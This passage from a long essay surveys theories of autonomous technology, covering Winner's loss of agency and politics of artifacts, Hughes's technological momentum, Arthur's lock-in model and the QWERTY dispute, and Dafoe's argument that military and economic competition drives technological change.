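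Winner's main evidence is the Russian Revolution. In *State and Revolution*, written in 1917, Lenin looked forward to workers governing industry themselves and to the eventual end of the division of labour. But he also wanted the most productive industry available, and thought modern factories required strict discipline. In 1918 he called for Russia to try the Taylor system, an American method of timing each motion in a job and prescribing the most efficient way to do it. Lenin was confident that the engineers who had obeyed the capitalists would obey the armed workers. By the 1970s, the Soviet Union had heavy industry and a powerful military, but it had not created a classless society or given workers control of the factories.

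The Bolshevik case is useful because the rulers' intentions changed so much, but Lenin wanted high output as much as any capitalist, and the technology served that aim. The Bolsheviks also faced a civil war and soon banned rival parties, which would have damaged workers' self-government whatever machines the factories used. Winner says it would be absurd to blame technology alone. The case supports the narrower conclusion that a change of owner will not transform working life if the new owner keeps the same machines, methods and production targets.

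If it matters so little who rules, technocracy doesn't have to mean rule by scientists. Winner thinks senators and ordinary voters can also produce it. They can see that jobs and electricity depend on a large system, so they vote to give its managers what they ask for.

Winner disagrees most clearly with Ellul about central control. Ellul expected technical systems to join up until the state had to coordinate them all. One of his examples was electricity, because separate local networks are expensive to run and engineers have good reasons to connect them. Winner agrees that systems tend to grow in this way but doubts that they will all come under one authority. An organisation that can manage its market and its regulator can also resist a central planner. Winner therefore expects power to remain divided among many large organisations whose demands shape what the state does. This describes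 the United States better than Ellul's prediction does.

### When nobody can say who decided

The remaining mechanism is loss of agency, in which a system becomes so complex that the people in it cannot direct it or say who is responsible for what it does. Each specialist understands a small part and must take the rest on trust. Electronics can make this worse by hiding the complexity. When clerks handled a bank's payments on paper, somebody had to attend to every step, but a computer can carry out the same steps out of sight.

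Winner questions the political scientist Charles Lindblom's argument that nobody needs to understand the whole system. Lindblom held that if officials make small changes and each agency looks after its own concerns, bargaining between the agencies will produce a reasonable result. But planners have improved one part of a city at a time and still produced congestion and sprawl. Lindblom's method works best when someone notices each mistake and has the power to correct it, and Winner's examples from war show how both conditions can fail.

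In the summer of 1966, American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam to reduce its ability and will to fight in the South. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that advised the Pentagon, found that the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on the North's ability to support the war in the South at the current level. Military intelligence had carefully counted the bridges and railway tracks destroyed, but it had treated the bombing and the fighting in the South as separate operations, so nobody had properly examined whether one affected the other. The analysts then proposed a barrier of sensors and weapons. They expected the North Vietnamese to overcome it and the Americans to keep improving it.

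In the other case, the ruler knew what he wanted but could not get it. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise. One of its forty corps alone needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and another 140 trains for its supplies, all on a fixed timetable. Later that day the Kaiser heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to halt the advance in the west. Moltke answered that "it cannot be done", because the arrangements had taken a year to complete.

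The historian Barbara Tuchman, from whom Winner takes the story, cites evidence that the army could have stopped. This makes the story a better example of lost agency but a worse example of autonomous technology. The railways allowed a change of plan, but the Kaiser didn't know enough to challenge his general, and the general staff had not prepared an alternative he could accept at short notice.

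Complexity also makes blame hard to assign. A presidential panel that studied the Pentagon in the late 1960s often could not find out where important decisions had been made. When Lieutenant William Calley stood trial for the massacre of Vietnamese civilians at My Lai, the defence said he was a cipher in a vast military machine, while his superiors said they had not known what was happening in the field. Winner observes that being close to the crime and being far from it both served as excuses, and he calls complex organisations "vast webs of extenuating circumstances".

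Winner saw the same difficulty coming in computing. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, argued that someone who writes a program that evolves may not understand its limits, and so does not deserve full credit for what it achieves. Winner replied that such a programmer could not then bear full responsibility for any harm the program did. But a person who knowingly releases a program that nobody understands can be responsible for taking that risk, even without knowing what the program will do.

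### Does the idea protect the powerful?

Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, complained that talk of runaway weapons hides the officials in charge. He was replying to the physicist Ralph Lapp, who doubted whether the United States could still control its arms-making apparatus. In *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), Melman called this kind of theory a "self-defeating mode of understanding". Citizens can oppose the officials who approve a weapons programme if they know who those officials are, but if they believe that the weapons are in charge, they have nobody to vote out. If they then give up, the programmes will continue, which will seem to confirm their belief.

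Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, shows how a guilty man can use the idea that people lose control of technology to excuse himself. He made this excuse in his memoirs, but long before that, at the Nuremberg trial, he had warned that unleashed technology might finish destroying humanity. The warning made him seem a kind of prophet, and Winner notes how willingly the public accepted this. Yet the tribunal convicted Speer for his part in forced labour, which was a policy and not a side effect of machinery. Winner cites the historian Geoffrey Barraclough, who thought that the Nazis were distinguished by their primitivism and that blaming technology was a way of avoiding this fact.

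Winner concedes that Melman's kind of criticism makes "a great deal of sense", that his own approach is one-sided, and that ideas of autonomous technology have sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies. But he argues that the more obvious ways of discussing politics miss some real questions, and that starting from the most extreme form of the idea reveals them. He also thinks replacing the people in charge would often change very little.

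This is a good enough reason to study the idea, but it is a weaker answer to Melman, who worried about what happens to citizens who believe it. Winner's own evidence often supports Melman. Moltke's staff chose to prepare a plan without an alternative. Officials who practise what Winner calls "plausible deniability" arrange not to receive damaging information, so that they can later say truthfully that they did not know. In such cases, people have partly created the confusion about responsibility to protect themselves.

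But Melman's advice to identify the top decision-makers also has limits. If the presidential panel on the Pentagon could not find who made a decision, ordinary citizens have little hope of doing so. They can still demand that a named person approve each major decision and answer for it. Loss of agency can reduce the blame of someone who could neither see nor change what was happening, but it reduces it much less if that person helped create the confusion. Speer does not have this excuse, because he ran a ministry and could see and change a great deal.

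### Sleepwalking, and taking things apart

Winner argues that technology works like legislation, because it settles how people live together and is often harder to repeal than a statute. A city built around the car, for example, obliges its residents to own one almost as firmly as a law would. Yet people seldom debate such arrangements the way they debate laws. Winner compares these people to delegates who slept through the 1787 convention that drafted the American constitution. He calls this somnambulism, or sleepwalking, and says it describes modern politics better than determinism does.

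Winner finds the same neglect in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Elsewhere he discusses machines that writers have imagined as alive, but here he is interested in the inventor's conduct. In the novel, unlike in most of the films, the creature is gentle when it wakes. The disasters follow because Victor Frankenstein panics, runs away and makes no provision for it. Winner thinks modern societies treat their inventions in much the same way.

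Winner's diagnosis leaves room for reform, because people who are sleepwalking can wake up. He suggests that the people a technology will affect should help design it, that non-experts should be able to understand it, and that it should be easy to alter. He also considers a technology worse if it makes people heavily dependent on it. These rules can conflict with one another and with safety. For example, an airliner that any passenger could understand and alter would be less safe.

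His more original proposal is "epistemological Luddism". The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines during the industrial revolution. Winner wants people to disconnect technologies temporarily to find out what they do. A group might agree to live without cars or television for a while, record what they missed, and then decide whether to go back to their old habits. An organisation could disconnect part of its system and study the confusion that followed. In some cases, Winner says, people could choose not to repair a technology when it breaks down.

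Giving up a technology temporarily to study its effects is sensible for a television set, but it works less well for the systems that worry Winner most. A city cannot turn off its water supply as an experiment. Small trials can also mislead. A family that gives up its car in a town built for drivers will learn how inconvenient that is, but not what life would be like in a town where nobody needed a car. To learn that, many people would have to change their habits together and perhaps rebuild the streets. Winner says sleepwalking societies rarely make that kind of collective decision.

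### The politics of artifacts

Winner developed the comparison with legislation in the essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Many scholars held that the social or economic system around a technology matters, not the technology itself. Winner agreed that this view was a needed corrective to naive determinism, but thought it could lead people to ignore the objects altogether. He described two ways an artifact can be political.

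Some artifacts are political because of how people designed or arranged them. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick installed new moulding machines at his reaper factory in Chicago, and they produced worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders, and unskilled workers could run the machines. After three years, with the union destroyed, the company abandoned the machines. The case is awkward for Ellul because an owner knowingly chose the less efficient method to gain power.

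Technology can also have political effects that nobody planned. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, which cut costs but was too expensive for small farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner says the researchers worked within a pattern in which new farm machinery regularly favoured large growers, and he does not accuse them of wanting this result.

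The most famous example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of the New York planner Robert Moses, says that Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who often had no car, away from his beaches and parks. The story appealed to people because it showed prejudice built into a physical structure. Latour (2022) describes Winner as claiming that technologies could embody oppression so deviously as to make it irreversible.

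In *Do Politics have Artefacts* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges showed that the story about Moses's low bridges does not hold up. He called it "counterfactual" and said that scholars had repeated it until it became almost impossible to question. The parkways were for private cars and their rules barred buses, so higher bridges would not have let buses through. Moses may well have been prejudiced, but the height of the bridges is poor evidence of it and made little difference to who reached the beach.

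In a reply to critics, *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account. Beyond the facts about one planner, he was interested in how far the shape of a building can explain social control. A bridge excludes people only in combination with things like traffic rules, bus routes and the price of a car, and changing any of these may change its effect.

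The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh accepts the correction in *The Public Thing* but says the story still illustrates how artifacts can have political consequences, whether or not anyone intends them. That is true in general, but a false story cannot be evidence for it, and the tomato harvester is a much better example. Even if the Moses story were true, it would not be a case of autonomous technology, because the outcome would have depended heavily on what one powerful man wanted.

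Winner also thought that some technologies are inherently political, in that they require a particular kind of authority or at least fit well with it. In these cases the designer's wishes matter much less. His clearest case is the atomic bomb, because any state that keeps such weapons, democratic or not, needs a strict chain of command to prevent theft or unauthorised use. Friedrich Engels had made a similar claim about factories, railways and ships at sea, which he thought could not run without some people obeying others.

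Engels's examples show how easily such claims can go too far. A railway needs a timetable, and drivers must obey the signals, or trains will collide. But the need for safety does not determine who should own the railway, how much its managers should earn, or whether the drivers may elect them.

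## Hughes and lock-in: why large systems become hard to change

Winner described how people adapt to large technical systems, but had less to say about when a system becomes too big to redirect. The American historian Thomas Hughes (1923–2014) thought this depended largely on how far the system had matured. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he compared the growth of electricity supply in Chicago, Berlin and London between 1880 and 1930. Engineers in the three cities knew much the same physics but built very different systems. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes explained that the British valued their local governments and for many years protected them by rejecting large regional networks. Yet he found that once a network had grown large, even powerful people had trouble redirecting it.

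### How a system grows

*Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) summarises several overlapping phases that Hughes saw in the life of a large system. During invention and development, an inventor works out a product and finds the engineers and money to make it. Thomas Edison, for example, designed a whole system for supplying light, including the bulb. In technology transfer, people take the system to other places. Growth brings more customers and larger equipment. The system then gains momentum, as past investments and decisions narrow the choices open to its managers. Finally, it shows a style that reflects local conditions. European cars of the 1950s were small, for instance, partly because governments taxed engine power and petrol was expensive.

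The parts of a growing system improve at different rates. Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part that lags and holds back the others. The term comes from military history, where it means a stretch of the front that has fallen behind the rest. Edison's reverse salient was the filament, which burned out too quickly for electric lighting to be practical.

Solving one such problem often creates another. In the nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors. Both changes disturbed the magnetic compass, and the errors became more serious as naval guns gained range. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) gives this as the background to the gyrocompass, which the American inventor Elmer Sperry and others introduced by the eve of the First World War. This resembles Ellul's self-augmentation, but Hughes thought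 the chain could end, because inventors have little left to correct once the parts of a system are in balance. Hughes also paid attention to who wanted the correction, noting that an arms race was funding Sperry's research.

### Electric power in Chicago

Samuel Insull, Edison's former secretary, took over the small Chicago Edison Company in 1892, when 20 firms were competing to supply the city. By 1907 he had consolidated them into a near-monopoly. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, describe the two technologies that made this possible. Alternating current could travel long distances at high voltage, so one power station could serve a whole region. Larger steam turbines produced cheaper electricity, partly because a pipe with three times the circumference carries nine times as much steam but needs only about three times as much metal.

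Cheaper electricity attracted more customers, whose payments helped buy even larger turbines. Insull's company bought 12-megawatt turbines in 1911 and a 208-megawatt one in 1929. In 2004 dollars, the US household price of a kilowatt-hour fell from about $5.44 in 1892 to 10 cents in 1970.

Insull also had to deal with idle machinery, because a lighting company needs enough capacity for the evening and much of it stands unused for the rest of the day. If a station can produce 100 megawatts but averages 30, its load factor is 30 per cent, and the sales from those 30 megawatts must pay for all 100. Insull therefore sought streetcar companies and factories as customers, since they used a lot of power during the day.

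In 1898 Insull argued that the government should regulate electricity companies. Official recognition as a monopoly would protect a company from a city takeover and reassure investors, who would then lend more cheaply. State commissions provided this recognition but had too few resources to supervise the companies closely. Bankers profited from the industry's need for capital, and manufacturers from its orders. Universities, starting with MIT and Cornell, set up degrees for its engineers, and customers enjoyed falling prices. By the 1920s, all these groups had their own reasons to keep the system growing in the same direction, even without a common plan.

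### What momentum consists of

Technological momentum is the growing resistance of a large, mature system to changes of direction. One source is sunk capital, money the owners have spent and cannot get back. Suppose electricity from an old power station costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, of which 3 cents repays the cost of building it and 4 cents pays for fuel and wages. A new design would cost 5 cents in total, but the owner will keep the old station running because closing it would save only 4 cents. The same holds for a dam or an AI data centre once somebody has paid for it.

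Standards also make the parts of a system depend on one another, since a factory full of motors built for one voltage cannot easily use another. Engineers look for work that suits their training. When American railway building levelled off in the late nineteenth century, many railway engineers used the same skills to build subways and elevated lines. Managers prefer what Hughes called conservative inventions, which improve the existing system, to radical ones, which might replace it. Hughes knew an inventor whose corporate employer encouraged him to leave and helped pay for his new workshop, to free him from the company's routines.

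Hughes's *Technological Momentum* shows several of these forces at work in the German chemical company BASF. During the First World War, a blockade left Germany desperately short of nitrogen compounds for fertiliser and explosives. BASF built large plants to make them by the Haber-Bosch process, which takes nitrogen from the air using high temperature, high pressure and a catalyst. After the war, these plants could make far more than anyone wanted to buy. Carl Bosch, who had helped invent the process and now chaired the managing board, looked for other products that the same equipment and engineers could make. The company introduced synthetic methanol in the early 1920s and then began trying to make petrol from coal, which became its largest research investment of the Weimar years. After the Nazis took power in 1933, the government contracted for large amounts of the petrol.

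Hughes overstates the case when he writes that momentum "swept" BASF into the Nazi programme of economic self-sufficiency. The company's surplus plant and expertise explain why it had a petrol process to offer, but not why a government wanted to buy synthetic petrol when imported oil was cheaper. The directors also still had to agree to supply it.

People can also create momentum on purpose. After the Second World War, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb expected production to end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, instead enlarged the uranium plants, persuaded General Electric to operate the plutonium reactors, and funded new laboratories and university research. Each step gave another organisation an interest in continuing the work. The inertia that the nuclear weapons system later seemed to have was partly the result of Groves's plan.

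Hughes's physical metaphor is limited because a technical system's momentum comes from many people continuing to find it worthwhile to do their part. A heavy train will coast for miles with the engine off, but a power company would fail within days if its staff stopped coming to work. As with the traffic jam, one person can change very little, but everyone together could change a great deal. Hirsh and Sovacool stress that momentum is not autonomy in the sense of technology acting independently of people.

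Hughes used momentum to settle a dispute between determinists and constructivists, who hold that social groups decide what form a technology takes. He argued that as a system matures, society shapes it less and it shapes society more, so constructivism explains young systems better and determinism explains mature ones better. The practical lesson is to intervene early, though that is also when people know least about what a technology will do. The rule is not exact, since American electricity companies faced more serious challenges in the 1970s than in the 1950s, when they were younger and smaller.

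### Lock-in without interests or plans

In Chicago, bankers, managers and regulators all gained from the system's growth. But the economist Brian Arthur showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that a technology can become almost impossible to displace even if nobody promotes it. Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. Once one side is clearly ahead, everyone else has a strong reason to join it. A trivial event, such as a dog running into the road, may determine which side wins.

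Arthur then built a model in which two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time and keep whatever they choose. Each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because users may find faults that the maker then corrects. Economists call this increasing returns.

Suppose half the adopters value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, while the other half value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier user of a technology adds 1 to its value, and people choose their favourite if the two are equal. At first, people take their favourite. If A gets two users ahead, someone who prefers B values the two equally and still takes B. If A gets three ahead, that person values A at 11 and B at 10, counting only A's three extra users, and takes A. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead grows with each newcomer.

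If the two kinds of people arrive in random order, the lead moves up or down by one each time, like a coin toss. It reaches three after nine adoptions on average, but one time in four it takes only three adoptions. Each technology has an even chance of winning. An observer who knew everybody's tastes could predict that one technology would take over the market, but not which.

A government that prefers B can change the result cheaply at the beginning but only at great expense later. When A leads by L users, persuading the next person who prefers B to choose it takes a subsidy of L − 2, which is 1 when the lead is 3 and 98 when it is 100. People who prefer A require a larger subsidy. At the start, paying just over 2 to each of the first three adopters would lock in B for a total of just over 6. Once A led by 10, the same result would require paying just over 12 to each of the next 13 adopters,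 for a total of just over 156.

Neither technology in this example is better overall, but a worse one can also win. Suppose everyone values A at 10 and B at 8, and each earlier user adds 1 to the value of A but 3 to the value of B. Each person makes the best choice available at the time, so the first takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. The tenth user of A gets a value of 19, whereas the tenth user of B would have got 35.

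Popularity can help a technology without causing lock-in. In the example with two kinds of people, if the benefit stopped growing after two users, everyone would stay with their favourite and the technologies would share the market. Some technologies become more expensive as they spread. Hydroelectric power does, because builders use the best dam sites first.

Arthur's model is a clear case of autonomy without intention. Once A leads by three, we can change the next person's preference from A to B, or the preferences of the next hundred people, and A will still win. Nobody in the model wants this result for its own sake or acts to bring it about. But A was not bound to win, since a different order of arrival at the start could have given the market to B. A process that nobody controls can therefore have more than one possible outcome, though determinists tend to assume otherwise.

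Arthur simplified his model by assuming that nobody owns A or B. An owner of B might sell it at a loss early to gain users, so the outcome would depend partly on the owner's plans and money. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, also found that rational guesses about what others will choose can strengthen lock-in, because people join the technology they expect to win.

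Nuclear power may be a real case of lock-in. Most power reactors use ordinary water, known as light water, to cool the core. Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water dominates, although engineers consider it inferior to other designs, largely because the US Navy had developed it heavily for submarines. The design therefore had a large head start by the time a civilian market appeared. The navy's decision was a deliberate choice by a powerful institution rather than a small random event, but nobody planned its effect on civilian power.

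### The dispute over the keyboard

Economists have argued most about a smaller example, the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars carrying the letters jammed when struck in quick succession, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and finished the layout. Its mechanics moved the R to the top row, which let salesmen impress customers by quickly typing TYPE WRITER from that row alone.

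At the start of the 1880s, there were only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Rival makers soon offered designs that did not jam, and some used a more sensible layout, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. David argues that touch typing saved QWERTY. Typists began learning the method on Remington's QWERTY layout in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted a skill that suited most employers' machines. Since a manufacturer could rearrange keys much more cheaply than a typist could relearn them, the main makers of rival machines were offering QWERTY by 1905.

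David concluded that competition had driven the industry to "the wrong system". His evidence was the keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague designed in 1932. David cited US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a 1944 navy study of fourteen typists found that they regained their old speeds after an average of 52 hours of training and were 74 per cent faster than before by the end.

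*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that Dvorak, who stood to gain from his rival keyboard, was the navy's expert on time-and-motion studies during the Second World War. A 1956 test for the American government found no advantage in retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard. Three ergonomic studies they cite found it only 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster. At 5 per cent, someone who spent 52 hours retraining would have to type for about 1,100 hours to recover that time, so many people could reasonably decide not to switch.

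Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument. Anyone can now change a computer's layout without buying new hardware, and very few people do, which would be strange if the gain were anywhere near 74 per cent. But much of David's history survives their criticism. Accidents in the design of early typewriters still determine where the letters are, so the keyboard, though a poor example of harm, is a good example of path dependence, the dependence of a final outcome on early and possibly accidental events.

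David admitted that one story could not show how often lock-in does harm. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for harmful lock-in in a laboratory market and found none. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. Their result is a reason to doubt that people will stay with a worse product whenever others use it. But it is weaker evidence about large systems, since people in a laboratory do not have to rebuild power stations or give up a trade to switch.

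Lock-in can also become harmful later, even if the original choice was good. Arthur thought the most common case was a technology that suited the conditions when people adopted it and remained after those conditions had changed. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) applies similar reasoning to fossil fuels. Industrial economies built engines, power stations, companies and laws around them, and these now slow the spread of cleaner alternatives. This argument does not require showing that people in 1900 chose wrongly.

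### What has broken momentum

The American electricity system began to change when its technology stopped improving. For decades, engineers had overcome each obstacle to larger and more efficient power stations, but in the 1960s and 1970s they met some they could not. The most efficient stations proved unreliable, and turbines of more than 1,000 megawatts developed distorted blades and other faults. The 1973 energy crisis then raised the price of fuel, and customers used to cheaper electricity faced higher bills. Growth in consumption fell from about 7 per cent a year to about 2.4 per cent over the following three decades.

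In 1978 Congress passed a law that encouraged small power plants, including factories that used the same steam to make electricity and run industrial processes. Hirsh and Sovacool say that the law's effects on the power companies were largely unintended. The small plants' competitiveness undermined the old argument that electricity was a natural monopoly, and regulators began to allow more competition. Technological drift can therefore weaken a system as well as build one up.

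A deliberate attack had succeeded in the 1930s, but with a narrower result. The Electric Bond and Share Company, a holding company that General Electric founded in 1905, controlled many local power companies through their shares. Hughes thought that only a historical event as large as the Great Depression could have broken its momentum. Investors suffered huge losses, the Roosevelt administration blamed the holding companies, and a 1935 law stopped them from combining power companies that were not next to each other. The law changed who owned the system, but engineers kept building larger stations and longer lines for another thirty years.

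American carmakers made a similar partial change after 1973. Expensive petrol led customers to buy small imported cars, which put pressure on Detroit, and environmentalists helped win laws on pollution and fuel use. Hughes took this as evidence that people can redirect a large system if they put pressure on several of its parts at once. Cars became smaller and cleaner, but there were no fewer of them. When officials in Los Angeles later proposed stronger environmental measures, oil refiners, carmakers, unions and motorists joined to resist them.

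Sovacool and colleagues add later phases to Hughes's scheme, in which a mature system is reorganised, meets serious challenges and may finally decline. One of their examples is British coal, which still produced about 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012. The last coal-fired power station closed in 2024, after a carbon tax, stricter pollution rules, and competition from gas and wind had made coal unprofitable. The policies changed what it cost to keep a station running, so the government did not have to persuade each owner to give up a working one.

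Sweden had to switch all its traffic at once to escape a lock-in like the one on Arthur's island. Swedes drove on the left, while their neighbours drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters opposed a change, but parliament later decided on one. After years of preparation, all traffic moved to the right at five o'clock in the morning on 3 September 1967. No driver could have begun the change alone, and small payments to drivers who switched early would only have caused accidents.

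## Competition as the force behind technological change

Momentum and lock-in help to explain why a society keeps a technology it already has, but not why countries with very different governments and religions nearly all acquired railways, power stations and modern rifles. By 2015, scholars used "technological determinism" mainly as a label for views they wanted to dismiss. Allan Dafoe argued that year that the determinists had seen a real pattern but lacked a mechanism that could produce it. If people make every decision about technology, something must lead so many of them to decide alike. Dafoe proposed that societies compete for wealth and military power, and that those that turn down a useful technology tend to lose.

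### Heilbroner's partial answer

Heilbroner (1967) made an earlier attempt at a mechanism in *Do Machines Make History?*, arguing that the technology of production follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". A society cannot build steam-mills until it has passed through the age of the hand-mill, or nuclear reactors until it has electricity. One reason is that people cannot apply knowledge they do not have. Another is that they may know how a machine works but be unable to make it. James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit their steam engine's piston to its cylinder because few workshops could shape large pieces of iron accurately. Other industries must also adapt their products to a new machine, which takes specialised firms and a large stock of capital.

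These constraints explain why some inventions came late, but not why people pursued them. In Heilbroner's example, manufacturers in France and then England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method failed because neither the government nor the market supported it enough. It succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it, labour was expensive and there were no craft guilds.

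Heilbroner looked to capitalism for the missing force behind technological change. In a market economy, prices and profits largely determine which inventions spread, so new technology reaches most people in a manner "as indifferent as it is imperious". Heilbroner thought the same would happen under any socialism that aimed at maximum output or minimum cost. Whoever owns a factory, it needs workers who keep to its timetable and supervisors who coordinate them. Heilbroner therefore thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial manager.

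In 1994, the collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, which Smith co-edited, reprinted this essay alongside a new one in which Heilbroner tried to explain more exactly how changes in machines change society. He compared the economy to a force field. A new machine alters costs and prices, and people who want to earn more or spend less respond in much the same way, as iron filings do near a magnet. When railways made freight cheap, for example, farmers hundreds of miles from a city began growing food for it without anyone telling them to. This account is clearer than the earlier one, but it works only where most people are trying to make or save money, so it explains little about a king or a party committee that does not care about profit. Dafoe's theory also covers such rulers, because they still face the risk of losing a war.

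### Military-economic adaptationism

Dafoe called the theory military-economic adaptationism. In biology, an adaptationist is someone who explains the features of living things mainly by natural selection. Dafoe applied the same reasoning to sociotechnical systems, and the argument depends on three conditions:

1. Groups use different technologies, or organise the same ones differently, and keep doing so for long enough that the differences have effects.
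2. Some of these arrangements make a group richer or better at fighting.
3. Groups compete so strongly that the richer and better-armed ones expand at the expense of the others, or the others copy them to survive.

If the conditions hold, arrangements that bring wealth and military power will spread in the long run, even if most people would have preferred something else. Ellul had remarked in passing that societies that do not adopt technique are defeated, but Dafoe made this idea central to the theory.

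If competition drives technological change, rulers should have more freedom to reject a technology when competition is weak. A government with no dangerous neighbours can spend generations resisting a technology it dislikes, while one that expects an invasion cannot. The theory therefore goes beyond determinism by predicting where determinism should fail.

A technology can spread without making people better off, and farming may be the largest example. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them. But a square kilometre of crops could feed many more people than the same area of forest, so farmers came to outnumber hunter-gatherers and took over most of the good land.

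The theory leaves much room for choice on a small scale. If fifty countries each decided freely whether to build railways, some parliaments might vote for them and some kings might forbid them, and a historian who studied any one country would find real arguments that could have gone either way. But the countries with railways could move troops and grain faster. After a century of wars and trade, most people would probably live under governments that had railways, whichever countries those turned out to be. Dafoe thought constructivists and determinists could both be right, because constructivists usually study a few people over a few years, while determinists compare whole societies over centuries.

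Competition also does not determine choices that have no effect on who wins. It may force a country to have railways, but it does not determine the colour of the trains, or whether the railways are publicly or privately owned, unless one kind of owner runs them much better.

### How a small advantage adds up

A little arithmetic shows how a technique could take over without persuading anybody. Suppose the people who adopt it account for 10 per cent of the world's output and their output grows by 5 per cent a year. Everyone else abstains, and their output grows by 3 per cent. Each year the ratio of adopters' output to abstainers' output is 1.05/1.03 times what it was the year before, a rise of just under 2 per cent. For the adopters to go from 10 per cent of the total to 90 per cent, this ratio has to go from 1:9 to 9:1, which is an 81-fold increase. The number of years needed is therefore

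n = ln 81 / ln(1.05/1.03) ≈ 229.

With growth of 10 per cent against 3 per cent, it takes about 67 years. In neither case does a single abstainer change sides.

After 229 years of growth at 3 per cent, the abstainers in this example produce more than 800 times as much as they did at the start. If they are content with that, their shrinking share does them no harm in itself. It starts to harm them when the adopters can use their greater size to conquer them or outbid them for land and fuel. Military competition therefore matters more in Dafoe's theory than the word "economic" might suggest.

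Now suppose a tax on the technique cuts the adopters' growth to 3 per cent. Their share stays at 10 per cent for as long as the tax lasts, although everyone still wants what they wanted before. A weaker tax that cut their growth only to 4 per cent would delay the takeover but not prevent it, and the adopters would reach 90 per cent after about 455 years. The tax must also apply to all adopters. If only one country imposes it, adopters elsewhere will keep growing at 5 per cent.

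### Changing before the defeat

Railways and rifles spread across much of the world within decades. One reason for this speed is that people watch what happens to others, work out what is likely to succeed, and adopt it before competition ruins them. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal that can see a cliff does not have to fall off it to learn that it is dangerous. In the same way, a general staff can learn what works by studying other countries' wars.

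If 2 per cent of the remaining non-adopters copy the adopters each year because they can see how well the adopters are doing, adopters reach 90 per cent of the total in about 69 years, instead of the 229 it would take without copying.

People can also adopt the values that help a group compete, and may then forget where those values came from. Future managers learn to cut costs in business school, before any rival has undercut them, and many come to regard waste as a fault in itself. This is one possible reason for the preference for efficiency that Ellul described at length but did not really explain. Competition can therefore shape a decision even when the people making it never mention a competitor.

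Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states helps explain why some countries adopt new technology faster than others. In their account, leaders who fear attack or coercion are more willing to bring in policies that speed adoption. Most research on these differences has looked at conditions inside countries.

But leaders can misjudge what will help them. Walton (2019) points out in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* that soldiers and politicians often regard technology as transformative, and that military historians can slip into the same assumption without noticing. A government may buy a weapon that would never have won it a war. The weapon then spreads because governments believe they need it to compete, and a constructivist could fairly count that belief as a social cause. The best way to tell real competitive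 pressure from a mistaken belief about it is to see whether governments change their behaviour when the threat to them grows or fades. Dafoe used two cases in which the threat both grew and faded.

### Britain's power stations

By the time of the First World War, Britain had some 600 independent power stations. London alone had 50 systems in 1918, using ten frequencies and 24 voltages, so an appliance that worked in one street might not work in the next. Engineers could have joined many of these systems, but Hughes found that the British valued local government and protected it.

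Works in Progress' *How the world's first electric grid was built* also describes their financial reasons. The law let a council buy out a private electricity company at book value after 42 years, so investors hesitated to fund large projects. Councils that ran their own power stations wanted to keep the revenue and the jobs, even where a neighbouring town could have supplied electricity more cheaply.

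The war made this arrangement very expensive. Munitions factories needed far more electricity just as miners were leaving for the army, and the price of coal more than doubled. Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, reports that Sheffield supplied 16.9 million units of electricity in 1912 and 44.9 million in 1915. In October 1915, with two boilers under repair at one of its power stations, Birmingham stopped its trams to keep the factories running. The Ministry of Munitions began deciding who could have new generating equipment, and in May 1916 the Board of Trade urged electricity suppliers to connect their systems. A town with an old, inefficient station could then take most of its power from a more efficient one in a neighbouring town and burn less coal.

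In Dafoe's reading, military competition overcame a local preference that had survived decades of engineering advice. Coleman's evidence suggests that the preference was weaker than that. Many local engineers were eager to connect their stations, and councils in Lancashire and Cheshire had set up a committee to look into doing so before the Board of Trade's appeal arrived. The war seems to have strengthened existing supporters of a larger system as well as overruling its opponents.

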